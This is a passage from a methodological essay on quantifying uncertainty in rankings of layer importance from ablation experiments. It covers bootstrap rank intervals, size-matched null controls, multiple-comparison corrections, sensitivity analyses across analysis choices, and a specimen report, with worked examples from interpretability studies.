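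4. For each layer, report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its ranks as a 95 percent rank interval, along with the share of resamples in which it came first.

Resampling has to keep each row whole, so that a prompt's results for all layers are drawn together. If a prompt is unusually sensitive to damage, most layers will have large effects on it, and this shared variation largely cancels when the researcher compares two layers. Drawing separate prompts for each layer would lose this pairing and usually make the ranking look less certain than it is.

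*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies a similar procedure to attention heads. It uses 1,000 resamples, with the same resampled prompts for any two methods it compares. It chose the heads once, from the original data, so the intervals describe the effects of those particular heads but don't show whether a new sample would have led to the same heads. Checking that requires repeating the selection in every resample, as step 2 does for the layer ranking.

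Some of the study's interventions also involve random draws, which are repeated 12 times. The spread across those repeats measures noise in the intervention, and it can be tiny even when the result would change completely on other prompts.

### All 256 resamples of the invented example

These are the effects on logit difference from the invented example, with one extra row for the gap between layers A and C:

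| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.825 |
| Layer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Layer C | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| A minus C | 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.875 |

Four prompts have only $4^4 = 256$ ordered resamples, so we can check all of them. Layer A beats layer C when the four drawn values in the last row add up to more than zero, which happens in 208 resamples. A loses in 32, including the 16 that contain only prompts 3 and 4. It ties in the remaining 16, such as the draw of prompts 1, 3, 3 and 3, where 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

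Ranking all three layers in every resample gives these counts:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 1.5 | Rank 2 | Rank 2.5 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 192 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Layer B | 52 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 176 |
| Layer C | 0 | 0 | 208 | 16 | 32 |

A comes first outright in 75 percent of the resamples and shares first place with B in another 5 percent. Its 95 percent rank interval is 1 to 3, so these prompts don't establish that A is first, or even that it isn't last.

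Layer C ranks second by average effect but never comes first, while layer B ranks last and comes first in 52 draws. B does well when prompts 3 and 4 dominate the draw and A does well otherwise, so one of them always beats C. No mixture of these four prompts, however large, could put C first, though adding a fifth prompt of a different kind might.

The bootstrap can only recombine the prompts in the sample, and four prompts are far too few to represent a task, so the counts here only illustrate the arithmetic. Even with a representative sample, the 75 percent would not be the probability that A is the most important layer.

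### Resampling whole templates

The procedure above treats prompts as independent, but prompts made from the same template share a structure, and their effects tend to be similar. If the claim is about the task in general, the researcher should use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts from each one drawn.

Suppose there are $G$ templates with $m$ prompts each. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of a layer's true average effect between templates, and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation between prompts within a template. The variance of the overall average is

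$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_\ell) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Gm}$$

With ten templates of 100 prompts each, $\sigma_T = 0.5$ and $\sigma_P = 1$, the standard error is 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from variation between templates. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent would give about 0.035, less than a quarter of the correct value. Adding more prompts per template would barely reduce the standard error, because it would shrink only the contribution from variation between prompts within a template.

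With a single template, a cluster bootstrap draws the same template every time, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. For the same reason, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives no prompt-sampling interval for a condition with only one matched pair of prompts. A researcher with one template can still resample its prompts individually, but the resulting interval applies only to that template.

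### Why overlapping intervals settle nothing

Papers often show each layer's average effect with an error bar, and readers tend to conclude that two layers with overlapping bars are indistinguishable. This is wrong when both layers were tested on the same prompts. The uncertainty in the gap between layers $i$ and $j$ depends on how their effects vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_i - \hat{\mu}_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mu}_i, \hat{\mu}_j)$$

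If two layers have average effects of 3.0 and 2.7 on 100 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 2, their 95 percent intervals are 2.6 to 3.4 and 2.3 to 3.1. These intervals overlap a lot, and they are the same whether or not the two layers' effects are correlated across prompts. The interval for the difference does depend on the correlation. If the correlation is 0.95, that interval is 0.18 to 0.42, and the first layer clearly has the larger effect. If the effects are uncorrelated, it is −0.25 to 0.85, and the order is uncertain.

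To estimate the sampling error in the difference between two layers' effects, researchers can subtract one effect from the other on each prompt and then bootstrap the differences. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), a study of how to rank academic journals, starts from a formula that adds the variances of the two items being compared and leaves out their covariance. For layers tested on the same prompts, that formula would usually make the confidence interval too wide.

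### Rank intervals when layers are nearly tied

Simple bootstrap rank intervals are too narrow when several items are tied or nearly tied. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) gives an example with five truly equal items, so each should have an average rank of 3. By luck, one item scores one standard error above the others. Its average rank over the bootstrap resamples is 1.95, because every resample starts from the observed scores, which include the lucky lead.

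One correction is to draw fewer items in each resample than the data contain, which adds noise and weakens any lead that arose by chance. In the same paper's ranking of schools, resamples about a third the size of the original data made the intervals 58 percent longer on average.

Another approach starts from the differences between layers. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that an interval for one item's rank has to control the errors in its comparisons with all the others at once. For layer $i$, the researcher computes an interval for $\mu_j - \mu_i$ for every other layer $j$, making the intervals wide enough that they all contain the true differences at once 95 percent of the time. The researcher can set the width with the bootstrap by finding the largest error among all the differences in each resample, measured in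 standard errors, and taking the 95th percentile of those maxima.

If $U_i$ layers are clearly above layer $i$ and $D_i$ are clearly below it, then in a model with $L$ layers the rank interval is

$$1 + U_i \;\le\; \text{rank of layer } i \;\le\; L - D_i$$

In the invented example, A beats C in 81 percent of the resamples and B in 75 percent, while C beats B in 69 percent. None of these gaps is clear, so every layer gets a rank interval of 1 to 3. Layer C's simple bootstrap interval was 2 to 3, which wrongly excluded first place based on four prompts.

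*Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) uses the same idea to measure the uncertainty of a whole ranking as the share of possible orders that are consistent with the data. Here all six orders are consistent with the data, so the share is 100 percent.

Wide intervals call for more prompts, and a researcher who cares only about the top layers can run most of the extra prompts on the layers that rank highest so far. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, propose a similar approach for the input variables of a predictive model. Their method ranks all the variables, drops the lower half and repeats. A version for a 32-layer model could test all the layers on 25 prompts, the top 16 on 50 more, the top eight on another 100 and the top four on another 200. This takes as many ablated runs as testing every layer on 100 prompts, but the four layers that remain get 375 prompts each.

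The method's guarantee holds only when the top items have no ties, so it doesn't cover tied top layers, which is where a guarantee would be most useful for ranking layers. The method can also eliminate a good layer early, after testing it on only 25 prompts.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

A researcher who has ranked the layers on two samples, or with two methods, needs a number for their agreement. The usual one is the Spearman correlation, the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks. Without ties it reduces to

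$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_\ell d_\ell^2}{L(L^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the difference between layer $\ell$'s two ranks.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of layers instead. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. The version called tau-b also allows for $T_1$ pairs tied only in the first ranking and $T_2$ tied only in the second:

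$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T_1)(P + Q + T_2)}}$$

In the invented example, logit difference ranks the layers A, C, B, while top-1 accuracy ranks B and C tied for first and A last. The two metrics rank A and B in opposite orders, and also A and C. B and C are tied only under top-1 accuracy. So $P = 0$, $Q = 2$, $T_1 = 0$ and $T_2 = 1$, and tau-b is $-2/\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or −0.82.

Top-$k$ Jaccard overlap is the Jaccard index of the two lists of the $k$ highest-ranked layers. It doesn't account for the order within each list or for layers ranked below the top $k$.

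A high correlation over all the layers can hide a change at the top. Suppose that the first layer in a 32-layer model falls to tenth place, and the nine layers it passes each move up by one:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.98 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.96 |
| Jaccard overlap, top 5 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap, top 3 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard overlap, top 1 | 0 |

Only nine of the 496 pairs of layers changed order, so the correlations barely changed, but a different layer now ranks first. A paper about the top layers should therefore report overlap at the $k$ it uses, along with the overlap expected by chance, which is high for large lists. Two random lists of 16 layers out of 32 share eight on average, for an overlap index of about 0.33.

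### Null controls of matched size

Even when a layer's effect is precise and repeatable, the layer's computation may not matter for the task, because any disturbance of the same size at the same point in the network might have done the same damage. A null control tests this with an ablation of matched size that does not target the claimed mechanism.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built such controls for MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that use attention in some blocks and recurrent Mamba parts in others. They ablated the Mamba or attention part of each block and left its MLP in place, so these results concern parts of layers.

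For a part with output $x$ and average output $\bar{x}$, mean ablation adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. For the null, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches anything the block computed. They ran every ablation and ten shuffles per block on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and defined the content effect as

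$$C = \text{drop in accuracy under ablation} - \text{drop under the shuffled null}$$

These are five of the 12 blocks in the smallest model, MambaVision-T, with accuracy in percentage points. L2B4 means block 4 of stage 2, counting both from zero.

| Block | Drop when ablated | Drop under null | Content effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4, attention | 1.132 | 1.295 | −0.163 | −0.305 to −0.003 |
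| L2B5, attention | 0.582 | 0.618 | −0.036 | −0.161 to 0.089 |
| L2B0, Mamba | 0.282 | 0.201 | 0.081 | −0.024 to 0.186 |
| L3B3, attention | 0.232 | 0.042 | 0.190 | 0.097 to 0.285 |
| L2B1, Mamba | 0.084 | 0.107 | −0.023 | −0.111 to 0.068 |

Ablating L2B4 does the most damage of any block, and with 50,000 images there is no doubt about its effect, but shuffled noise at the same point (the null) does at least as much damage. L3B3 ranks only eighth by ablation damage, yet it is the only block where ablation is clearly worse than the null. Across all 12 blocks, damage from ablation and damage from the null had a Spearman correlation of 0.83, so the ranking mostly shows where the network is fragile.

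Kousar and Zia also tested two image transformers without Mamba to check that the shuffled null doesn't always match the real ablation, which would make it useless as a control. The content effect was significant in seven of 12 layers of DeiT-Small and eight of 12 blocks of Swin-T. In some of them the null did more damage than the ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled null caused a 10.1-point drop and the real ablation a 1.4-point drop, perhaps because shuffling puts large values where the network expects small ones. To check for this in MambaVision, they randomly flipped the signs of the values without moving them, and got nearly the same results as with shuffling.

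The controls changed several conclusions:

- L2B4 lost its claim to special importance, at least as a single block. Ablating all six attention parts together cost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. The harsher of two matched nulls cost 7.8, so the attention parts do carry content that single ablations miss.
- Three blocks in the largest MambaVision model seemed to have content effects when the null used one shuffle. With ten shuffles, none of the three was significant.
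- MambaVision at first seemed to have far smaller content effects than the other models. But its blocks do little damage of any kind. As a share of the damage, the content effect was 0.20 in MambaVision-T, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

A small experiment can fail to find a difference between ablation and null even if one exists, so a non-significant content effect does not show that they are equal. Kousar and Zia therefore set a margin of 0.10 points before the main runs and checked whether the whole interval fell inside it. Averaged over the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the 90 percent interval was −0.044 to 0.016, which is within the margin. The same test can be used for any claim that two layers are equally important.

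An engineer deciding whether to delete L2B4's attention part still has to count the full 1.1 points.

### Correcting for many layers

Testing 32 layers at the usual 5 percent level gives 1.6 false positives on average if none of them has an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 81 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$.

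Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/32$, the next with $0.05/31$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In MambaVision-T, five of the 12 blocks, including L2B4, had a content effect whose individual 95 percent interval excluded zero. After Holm's correction, only the effect in L3B3 remained significant.

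The number of tests needed depends on the claim. With 32 layers, testing whether each layer has any effect takes 32 tests, testing whether one layer named in advance ranks above all the others takes 31, and testing the complete order takes 496, one for each pair of layers.

### Random circuits and random networks

Researchers applied formal tests to circuits before size-matched nulls for blocks appeared. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set three strict conditions for a circuit: it should perform as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing related to the task, and it should contain no unnecessary edges. They used the Bonferroni correction for the last condition because they tested many edges.

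Two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the IOI and Greater-than circuits failed all three.

Two easier tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To show at the 5 percent level that it beats at least 90 percent of all random circuits, a circuit has to beat 96 of the 100, because it could beat 90 by luck. The IOI and Greater-than circuits did better than random circuits containing up to about 90 percent of the model's edges, so they were far from arbitrary even though they failed the strict tests.

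A circuit passes two of the strict tests when they find no evidence of a flaw, so too little data makes passing easier, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The MambaVision study avoids this with an equivalence margin, under which an uncertain result counts as a failure.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should state an alternative hypothesis about the computation, build a network in which it is true, and run the same analysis on that network. The simplest such network has the same architecture but random weights.

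With $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the result on the real model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ for the results on $B$ null networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ null networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Twenty can therefore give a p-value below 0.05 for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction over 32 layers would need at least 639.

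The choice of null can change the conclusion. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 versions of the model with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers beat the random networks. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings, and even random layers preserved it.

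This test needs some adaptation for layer ablation, because a network with random weights can't do the task, so ablation can't meaningfully lower its accuracy. KL divergence would still show whether an untrained network has a similar pattern over depth, such as a spike at layer 0. If it does, the architecture alone could explain that part of the ranking.

The paper also distinguishes estimation error, which more data reduces, from cases where several explanations fit the data equally well. For example, two layers may each compensate when the other is ablated. If ablating either one alone changes nothing on any prompt, both get an estimated effect of zero with a zero-width interval, however many prompts the researcher adds.

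### Choosing on one set and testing on another

A top-ranked layer's score tends to be too high on the prompts used to rank it, and scoring the layer on new prompts removes that bias. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used this approach with attention heads in Laya, an encoder with 28 layers and 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a short name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya often followed the name. The researchers call this the name shortcut.

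The ranking orders all 448 heads by how much ablating each one weakened the shortcut on 80 questions from two sets of answer options, departments and topics. The test used 160 questions from two other sets, hardware failures and sentiments. It also included ablations of five random groups of heads of each size for comparison. The last two columns show accuracy on questions with the correct names, which a clean intervention would leave unchanged.

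| Heads ablated | Shortcut, top heads | Shortcut, random heads | Accuracy, top heads | Accuracy, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | – | 90.3% | – |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

The ranking holds on the new questions, but only weakly for the top-ranked heads. Ablating the best three heads did no better than ablating random ones. On the selection questions, the largest effect of any single head on the shortcut rate was 8.8 points, or seven of 80 questions, and Khan and colleagues consider such effects within the noise. Ablating 40 or 80 heads greatly reduced the shortcut rate but also seriously damaged ordinary accuracy, so those heads also do much besides reading names.

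With the top ten heads ablated, the 95 percent interval for the shortcut rate was 59.3 to 73.7, compared with 67.8 to 81.1 for the intact model. The overlap does not settle whether ablation changed the rate, because both rates come from the same questions.

The effect of intervening on a band of layers carried over to held-out data much better. In layers 14 to 17, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each option's marker (the token where the model scores that option) to the option's name. The shortcut rate fell from 58.8 to 13.1 percent on the selection sets and from 75.0 to 19.4 percent on the held-out sets. The paired interval for the held-out reduction was 48.1 to 63.1 percentage points.

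They had also written down numerical predictions before running the experiments. Nine of the 12 failed, including the prediction that the ten best heads would cut the held-out shortcut by at least 20 points, when the actual cut was 8.1. They had also expected the model to read the names in the first third of the network. Without the written predictions, they could easily have presented layers 14 to 17 as the expected result.

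Using different option sets tests both for sampling error and for whether the ranking depends on the kind of question, which is closer to the evidence needed for most claims about a task. New questions from the same option sets would have tested only for sampling error. However, the model had been fine-tuned on all four sets, including the held-out ones, so the test shows that the choice of heads and layers carries over to the held-out sets, but not how the model handles unfamiliar options.

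### What the intervals leave out

All these intervals describe how the results would vary if someone repeated the same analysis on new prompts of the same kind. They don't cover a different metric, a template outside the sample or another ablation method. With a million prompts like the four in the invented example, each layer's rank interval would shrink to a single place, but layer A would rank first by logit difference and last by probability.

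In the MambaVision study, for example, Kousar and Zia repeated the comparison with larger images, which changes the average output that mean ablation inserts. With averages recomputed for the larger images, the content effect over all blocks was 0.23 points, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.33. With the old averages, it was −0.005 points, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.09. Each interval fairly describes the sampling error, but neither includes the difference made by the choice of averages.

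Variation between training runs is also missing. Kousar and Zia couldn't measure it because only one trained version of each MambaVision model is public. Resampling images or prompts can show how certain a ranking is for one trained model, but to support a claim about an architecture, researchers need to train several models from different seeds and resample the models themselves.

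## How should the analyst's own choices be reported?

Let $s$ be one complete set of choices, consisting of the metric, the templates, the replacement value and any cut-offs. Let $\mu_\ell(s)$ be the average effect of layer $\ell$ under those choices. Using more prompts brings the estimate closer to $\mu_\ell(s)$, but does not change the difference between $\mu_\ell(s)$ and $\mu_\ell(s')$, the average effect under a different set of choices $s'$.

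Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that researchers begin by stating the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. One example is the average fall in logit difference, over IOI sentences in both name orders, when zeros replace the output of layer 9. Stating this estimand settles most of $s$ and lets readers see which choices are still open.

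### Varying the choices and averaging over them

A sensitivity analysis repeats the work with other defensible settings and reports how much the conclusion changes. If the settings are different ways of measuring the same thing, such as resample ablation with different source prompts, the researcher can also average the results.

When different settings answer different questions, averaging their results doesn't answer any of those questions. In the invented example, logit difference ranks the layers A, C, B, while probability ranks them B, C, A. Every layer has an average rank of 2, so all three look equally important, which neither metric supports. Adding loss as a third metric puts B first with an average rank of 1.67, but only because probability and loss both give extra weight to the close prompts. The result therefore depends on how many metrics of each kind the researcher happened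 to include.

For settings that share a metric, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggest a simple measure of sensitivity:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max_s m(s) - \min_s m(s)}{\text{average of } m(s)}$$

Here $m(s)$ is the result under settings $s$. This sensitivity measure works for a single effect but can mislead for a ranking. In Guo and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 small under three replacement values, the first MLP has a sensitivity of 0.79 and the attention part of layer 9 has a sensitivity of 1.18. Both sensitivities are high, but the MLP scored higher than the attention part under all three values, so their order did not change. A paper about rankings should therefore give each layer's highest and lowest rank across the settings.

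### One task analysed 15,840 ways

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran the largest sensitivity analysis of this kind, on the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. He varied seven analysis choices in combination, took every setting from published software, and fixed the plan before the main runs. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers.

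The most common statement, from 41 percent of the circuits, described a large circuit in the early layers. The next, from 28 percent, described a small circuit in the late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. Mahale then recalculated this figure for pairs of analyses that shared one setting:

| Setting that both analyses share | Pairs that disagree |
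|---|---|
| None required | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Size cut-off | 70.7% |
| Type of contrasting prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random draw of prompts | 73.1% |

Using the same draw of prompts removed almost none of the disagreement, so a larger sample probably wouldn't remove much either. Using the same metric removed the most, but standardizing any single choice still left much of the disagreement.

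The 73 percent figure overstates the disagreement about depth, because much of it comes from circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges got the early-layer label. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the part of the statement about size, 27.1 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits. That is better than chance, but still a lot of disagreement for labels as coarse as early, middle and late.

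Some of the disagreement also arises because the metrics measure different things. Of the four metrics, sufficiency tests whether the circuit can do the task alone, while comprehensiveness tests how much performance the model loses without it. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit, and the share ranged by metric from 0.3 percent under comprehensiveness to 78 percent under sufficiency.

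Mahale calculates no p-values across the analyses because someone chose the settings rather than sampling them at random. He proposes reporting the share of analyses that support the most common statement, and accepting that statement only if the share reaches a threshold set in advance, such as 80 percent. For a layer ranking, this would be the share of settings under which the named layer comes first. The study covers one task in one small model, and its circuits consist of edges, so its percentages don't carry over to layers.

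### Counting how often an edge appears

A researcher can also sort the parts of a result by how well they survive changes in the settings. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, which show how learned features inside a model affect one another and the answer to one prompt. The full graph is huge, so researchers prune it with two cut-offs, one for features and one for edges. Parekh prunes the same graph under $B$ pairs of cut-offs and calculates how often each edge $e$ remains:

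$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of configurations that keep } e}{B}$$

An edge that every configuration keeps is *core*. One that at least half of them keep is *contingent*, and anything below half is *noise*.

The configurations should not each be stricter than the last, because the core would then be whatever the strictest one keeps and the others would add nothing. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict cut-off for features with a loose one for edges in some configurations, and doing the reverse in others.

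He tested nine configurations on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that any configuration kept, but it retained 81 percent of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama. It retained more weight than an equal number of random edges on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts.

In a more direct test, Parekh copied the core features' activations from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average. The shift was 6.8 for random features, 1.6 for features of similar influence, and 34.2 for the full set of features that any configuration kept.

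The frequency $s(e)$ depends on which configurations the researcher includes, as Parekh acknowledges. Suppose three of five configurations keep an edge, which makes it contingent. Adding four stricter configurations that all drop the edge lowers its frequency to 3/9 and reclassifies it as noise. Adding four looser ones that all keep it instead raises the frequency to 7/9, even though the model is the same. Parekh also varied only the cut-offs, so a core edge could still disappear with another wording or metric.

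The frequency also doesn't measure an edge's importance very well. In a smaller analysis with three configurations, its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.29, and the contingent edges carried 45 percent of the total influence. The label "noise" is too strong for an edge that four out of nine configurations keep.

An analyst can easily make the same count for layers, for example by recording how often each one ranks in the top three. The paper should then list every configuration beside the count, and keep separate counts for metrics that measure different things.

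### Random deletions and abstention

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep the analysis fixed and vary the data. Their method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs a circuit-discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds $\tau$, and as out if the share that omit it exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

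The guarantee covers small edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. In the image experiments, $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95. A replaced image survives deletion in only 40 percent of the runs, so it can change the outcome of at most 40 percent. A component that more than 95 percent of the runs included must still appear in more than 55 percent, which is a majority. The same argument for $r$ edits requires

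$$\tau - \big(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big) \ge 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With these settings $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a single edit to a set of 50 images. Anani and colleagues state that a certified decision would stay the same after the edit, but their proof shows only that the majority would stay the same. With a majority of 55 percent, a fresh run of the method would abstain. The guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence and doesn't cover a different metric, ablation method or model.

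A guarantee that covers more edits requires more deletion, which can leave very little data. For the Greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the method deleted each of 100 prompts with 99 percent probability to cover 50 edits. This leaves one prompt per run on average, and more than a third of random draws would contain none.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 classes. The average Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even in the ten least stable classes. But the seeds changed only which of the same 50 images the method deleted. The share of 1,000 runs that include a component has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so we should expect close agreement.

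These figures are for channels in an image classifier, so they do not show that the layers of a language model would be similarly stable. The language experiments used edges in GPT-2 small, where the certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones on the original kind of prompt and had 38 to 75 percent fewer edges.

Abstention is still a good idea for layer rankings. Deleting each prompt of the invented example with probability 0.5 gives 16 equally likely subsets. By logit difference, layer A ranks first in 12 of them and B in three, and one subset is empty. A's share is 75 percent, so with a threshold of 95 percent the analyst would abstain on whether A comes first. Layer C never comes first, so the rule would certify that it isn't first. However, the formula gives $r = 0$, so this certificate wouldn't hold if even one prompt were added.

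### A minimum level of stability

Méloux and colleagues want every circuit paper to report how much the circuit and its error vary over bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They say a paper whose circuit falls short should carry a warning. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test other settings and replacement values, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings or values.

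In their own bootstrap test of eight model-task combinations, only the one with a single-edge circuit meets this demanding standard.

How demanding a threshold of 0.8 is depends on the length of the list of top layers. Two lists that differ by one layer have an index of 0.67 if they are top-five lists and 0.82 if they are top-ten lists. For a list of one, the index is the chance that two resamples have the same top layer. If only two layers compete, one must rank first in about 89 percent of resamples for the index to reach 0.8. In the invented example, with ties broken at random, the index for the top layer by logit difference is 0.65.

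A high score also doesn't show that the result is right. When Méloux and colleagues drew new subject-verb datasets for Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits had an average index of 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on 77 percent of prompts. A tie-break rule that always picks the first layer on the list would score a perfect 1 if the layers always tied. The false depth effect from blank spaces would probably score high too, since it recurred in every model that Li and colleagues tested on those two corpora.

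The threshold can also exclude a useful result. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core and many changing minor edges gets a low score. I would report stability, but I would not use a single threshold to decide whether a finding is publishable.

### What papers report, and what the checks cost

Nobody seems to have counted how many ablation papers report uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues say circuit papers seldom do, and Asiaee (2026) says in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers usually summarise patching and ablation experiments with a single estimate, but neither gives a figure.

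*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten well-known interpretability papers. Three contained a partial sensitivity analysis, and none contained a test that could have falsified its causal claim. This is the closest thing to a count of such checks, but Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so it isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also report that none of 30 papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. This is weaker evidence, because the people checking those papers read only the abstracts and basic details.

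Some standards exist. A conference checklist reproduced in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes an instruction to state which sources of variation the error bars capture. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend trying several prompt distributions in patching studies, but note that the field has no standard process for checking whether researchers have done so.

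Cost is a poor excuse for leaving out most of these checks when the components are whole layers. Measuring every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on 100 prompts takes about 6.5 million runs of the model, while ablating its 12 layers takes 1,200. For a 32-layer model and 500 prompts, the main sweep takes 16,000 ablated runs, and the checks add the following:

| Check | Extra ablated runs |
|---|---|
| Other metrics, tie rules or cut-offs | 0, if the sweep saved the necessary outputs |
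| Bootstrap or random deletion of prompts | 0 |
| Another replacement value | 16,000 |
| Another template with 500 prompts | 16,000 |
| Ten shuffled null controls for every layer | 160,000 |
| Ten shuffled null controls for the top five layers | 25,000 |

Mahale's study saved work in the same way, running the discovery software only 1,320 times for 15,840 analyses. Parekh's nine configurations added 5.5 percent to the running time. Anani and colleagues reused stored scores for each image, so 1,000 deletions took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run, rather than 1,000 times as long.

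Asiaee's method can reduce the number of runs further because its intervals remain valid when a researcher checks the results along the way and stops once they are clear. In his experiments, the more efficient of its two versions reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. The method needs a score with fixed limits, so it suits accuracy or probability better than logit difference.

### A specimen report

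The invented example is still missing some details a real report would need. Suppose the researcher used zero ablation, took all four prompts from one template, and treated logit difference as the main metric from the start.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which layer's removal most reduces the model's preference for the correct token over the chosen wrong one? |
| Prompts | Four from one template, with none excluded; the intact model answers all four correctly |
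| Intervention | Zero ablation of one whole layer at a time |
| Scored token | The answer token only |
| Tie rule | Layers with equal scores share a rank |
| Uncertainty | All 256 bootstrap resamples of the four prompts |
| Not tested | Other templates, other replacement values, null controls, new prompts |
| Evidence against the claim | Another layer has a clearly larger effect on new prompts from the template |

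The results for all three metrics go side by side, including those that disagree with the main one:

| | Drop in logit difference (main) | Drop in log probability | Drop in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 1.825 | 0.129 | 0 |
| Layer B | 0.875 | 0.294 | 0.5 |
| Layer C | 0.95 | 0.197 | 0.5 |
| Order | A, C, B | B, C, A | B and C tied, then A |
| First place in resamples | A 75%, B 20%, A and B tied 5% | B 77%, A 23% | B and C tied 94%, all tied 6% |
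| 95% rank interval, every layer | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The evidence permits this wording:

> On four prompts from one template, zero-ablating layer A caused the largest average drop in logit difference (1.8, compared with 0.95 for C and 0.88 for B) but changed no answers. Zero-ablating either B or C changed two of the four answers. The sample is too small to establish how the layers would rank on new prompts from this template.

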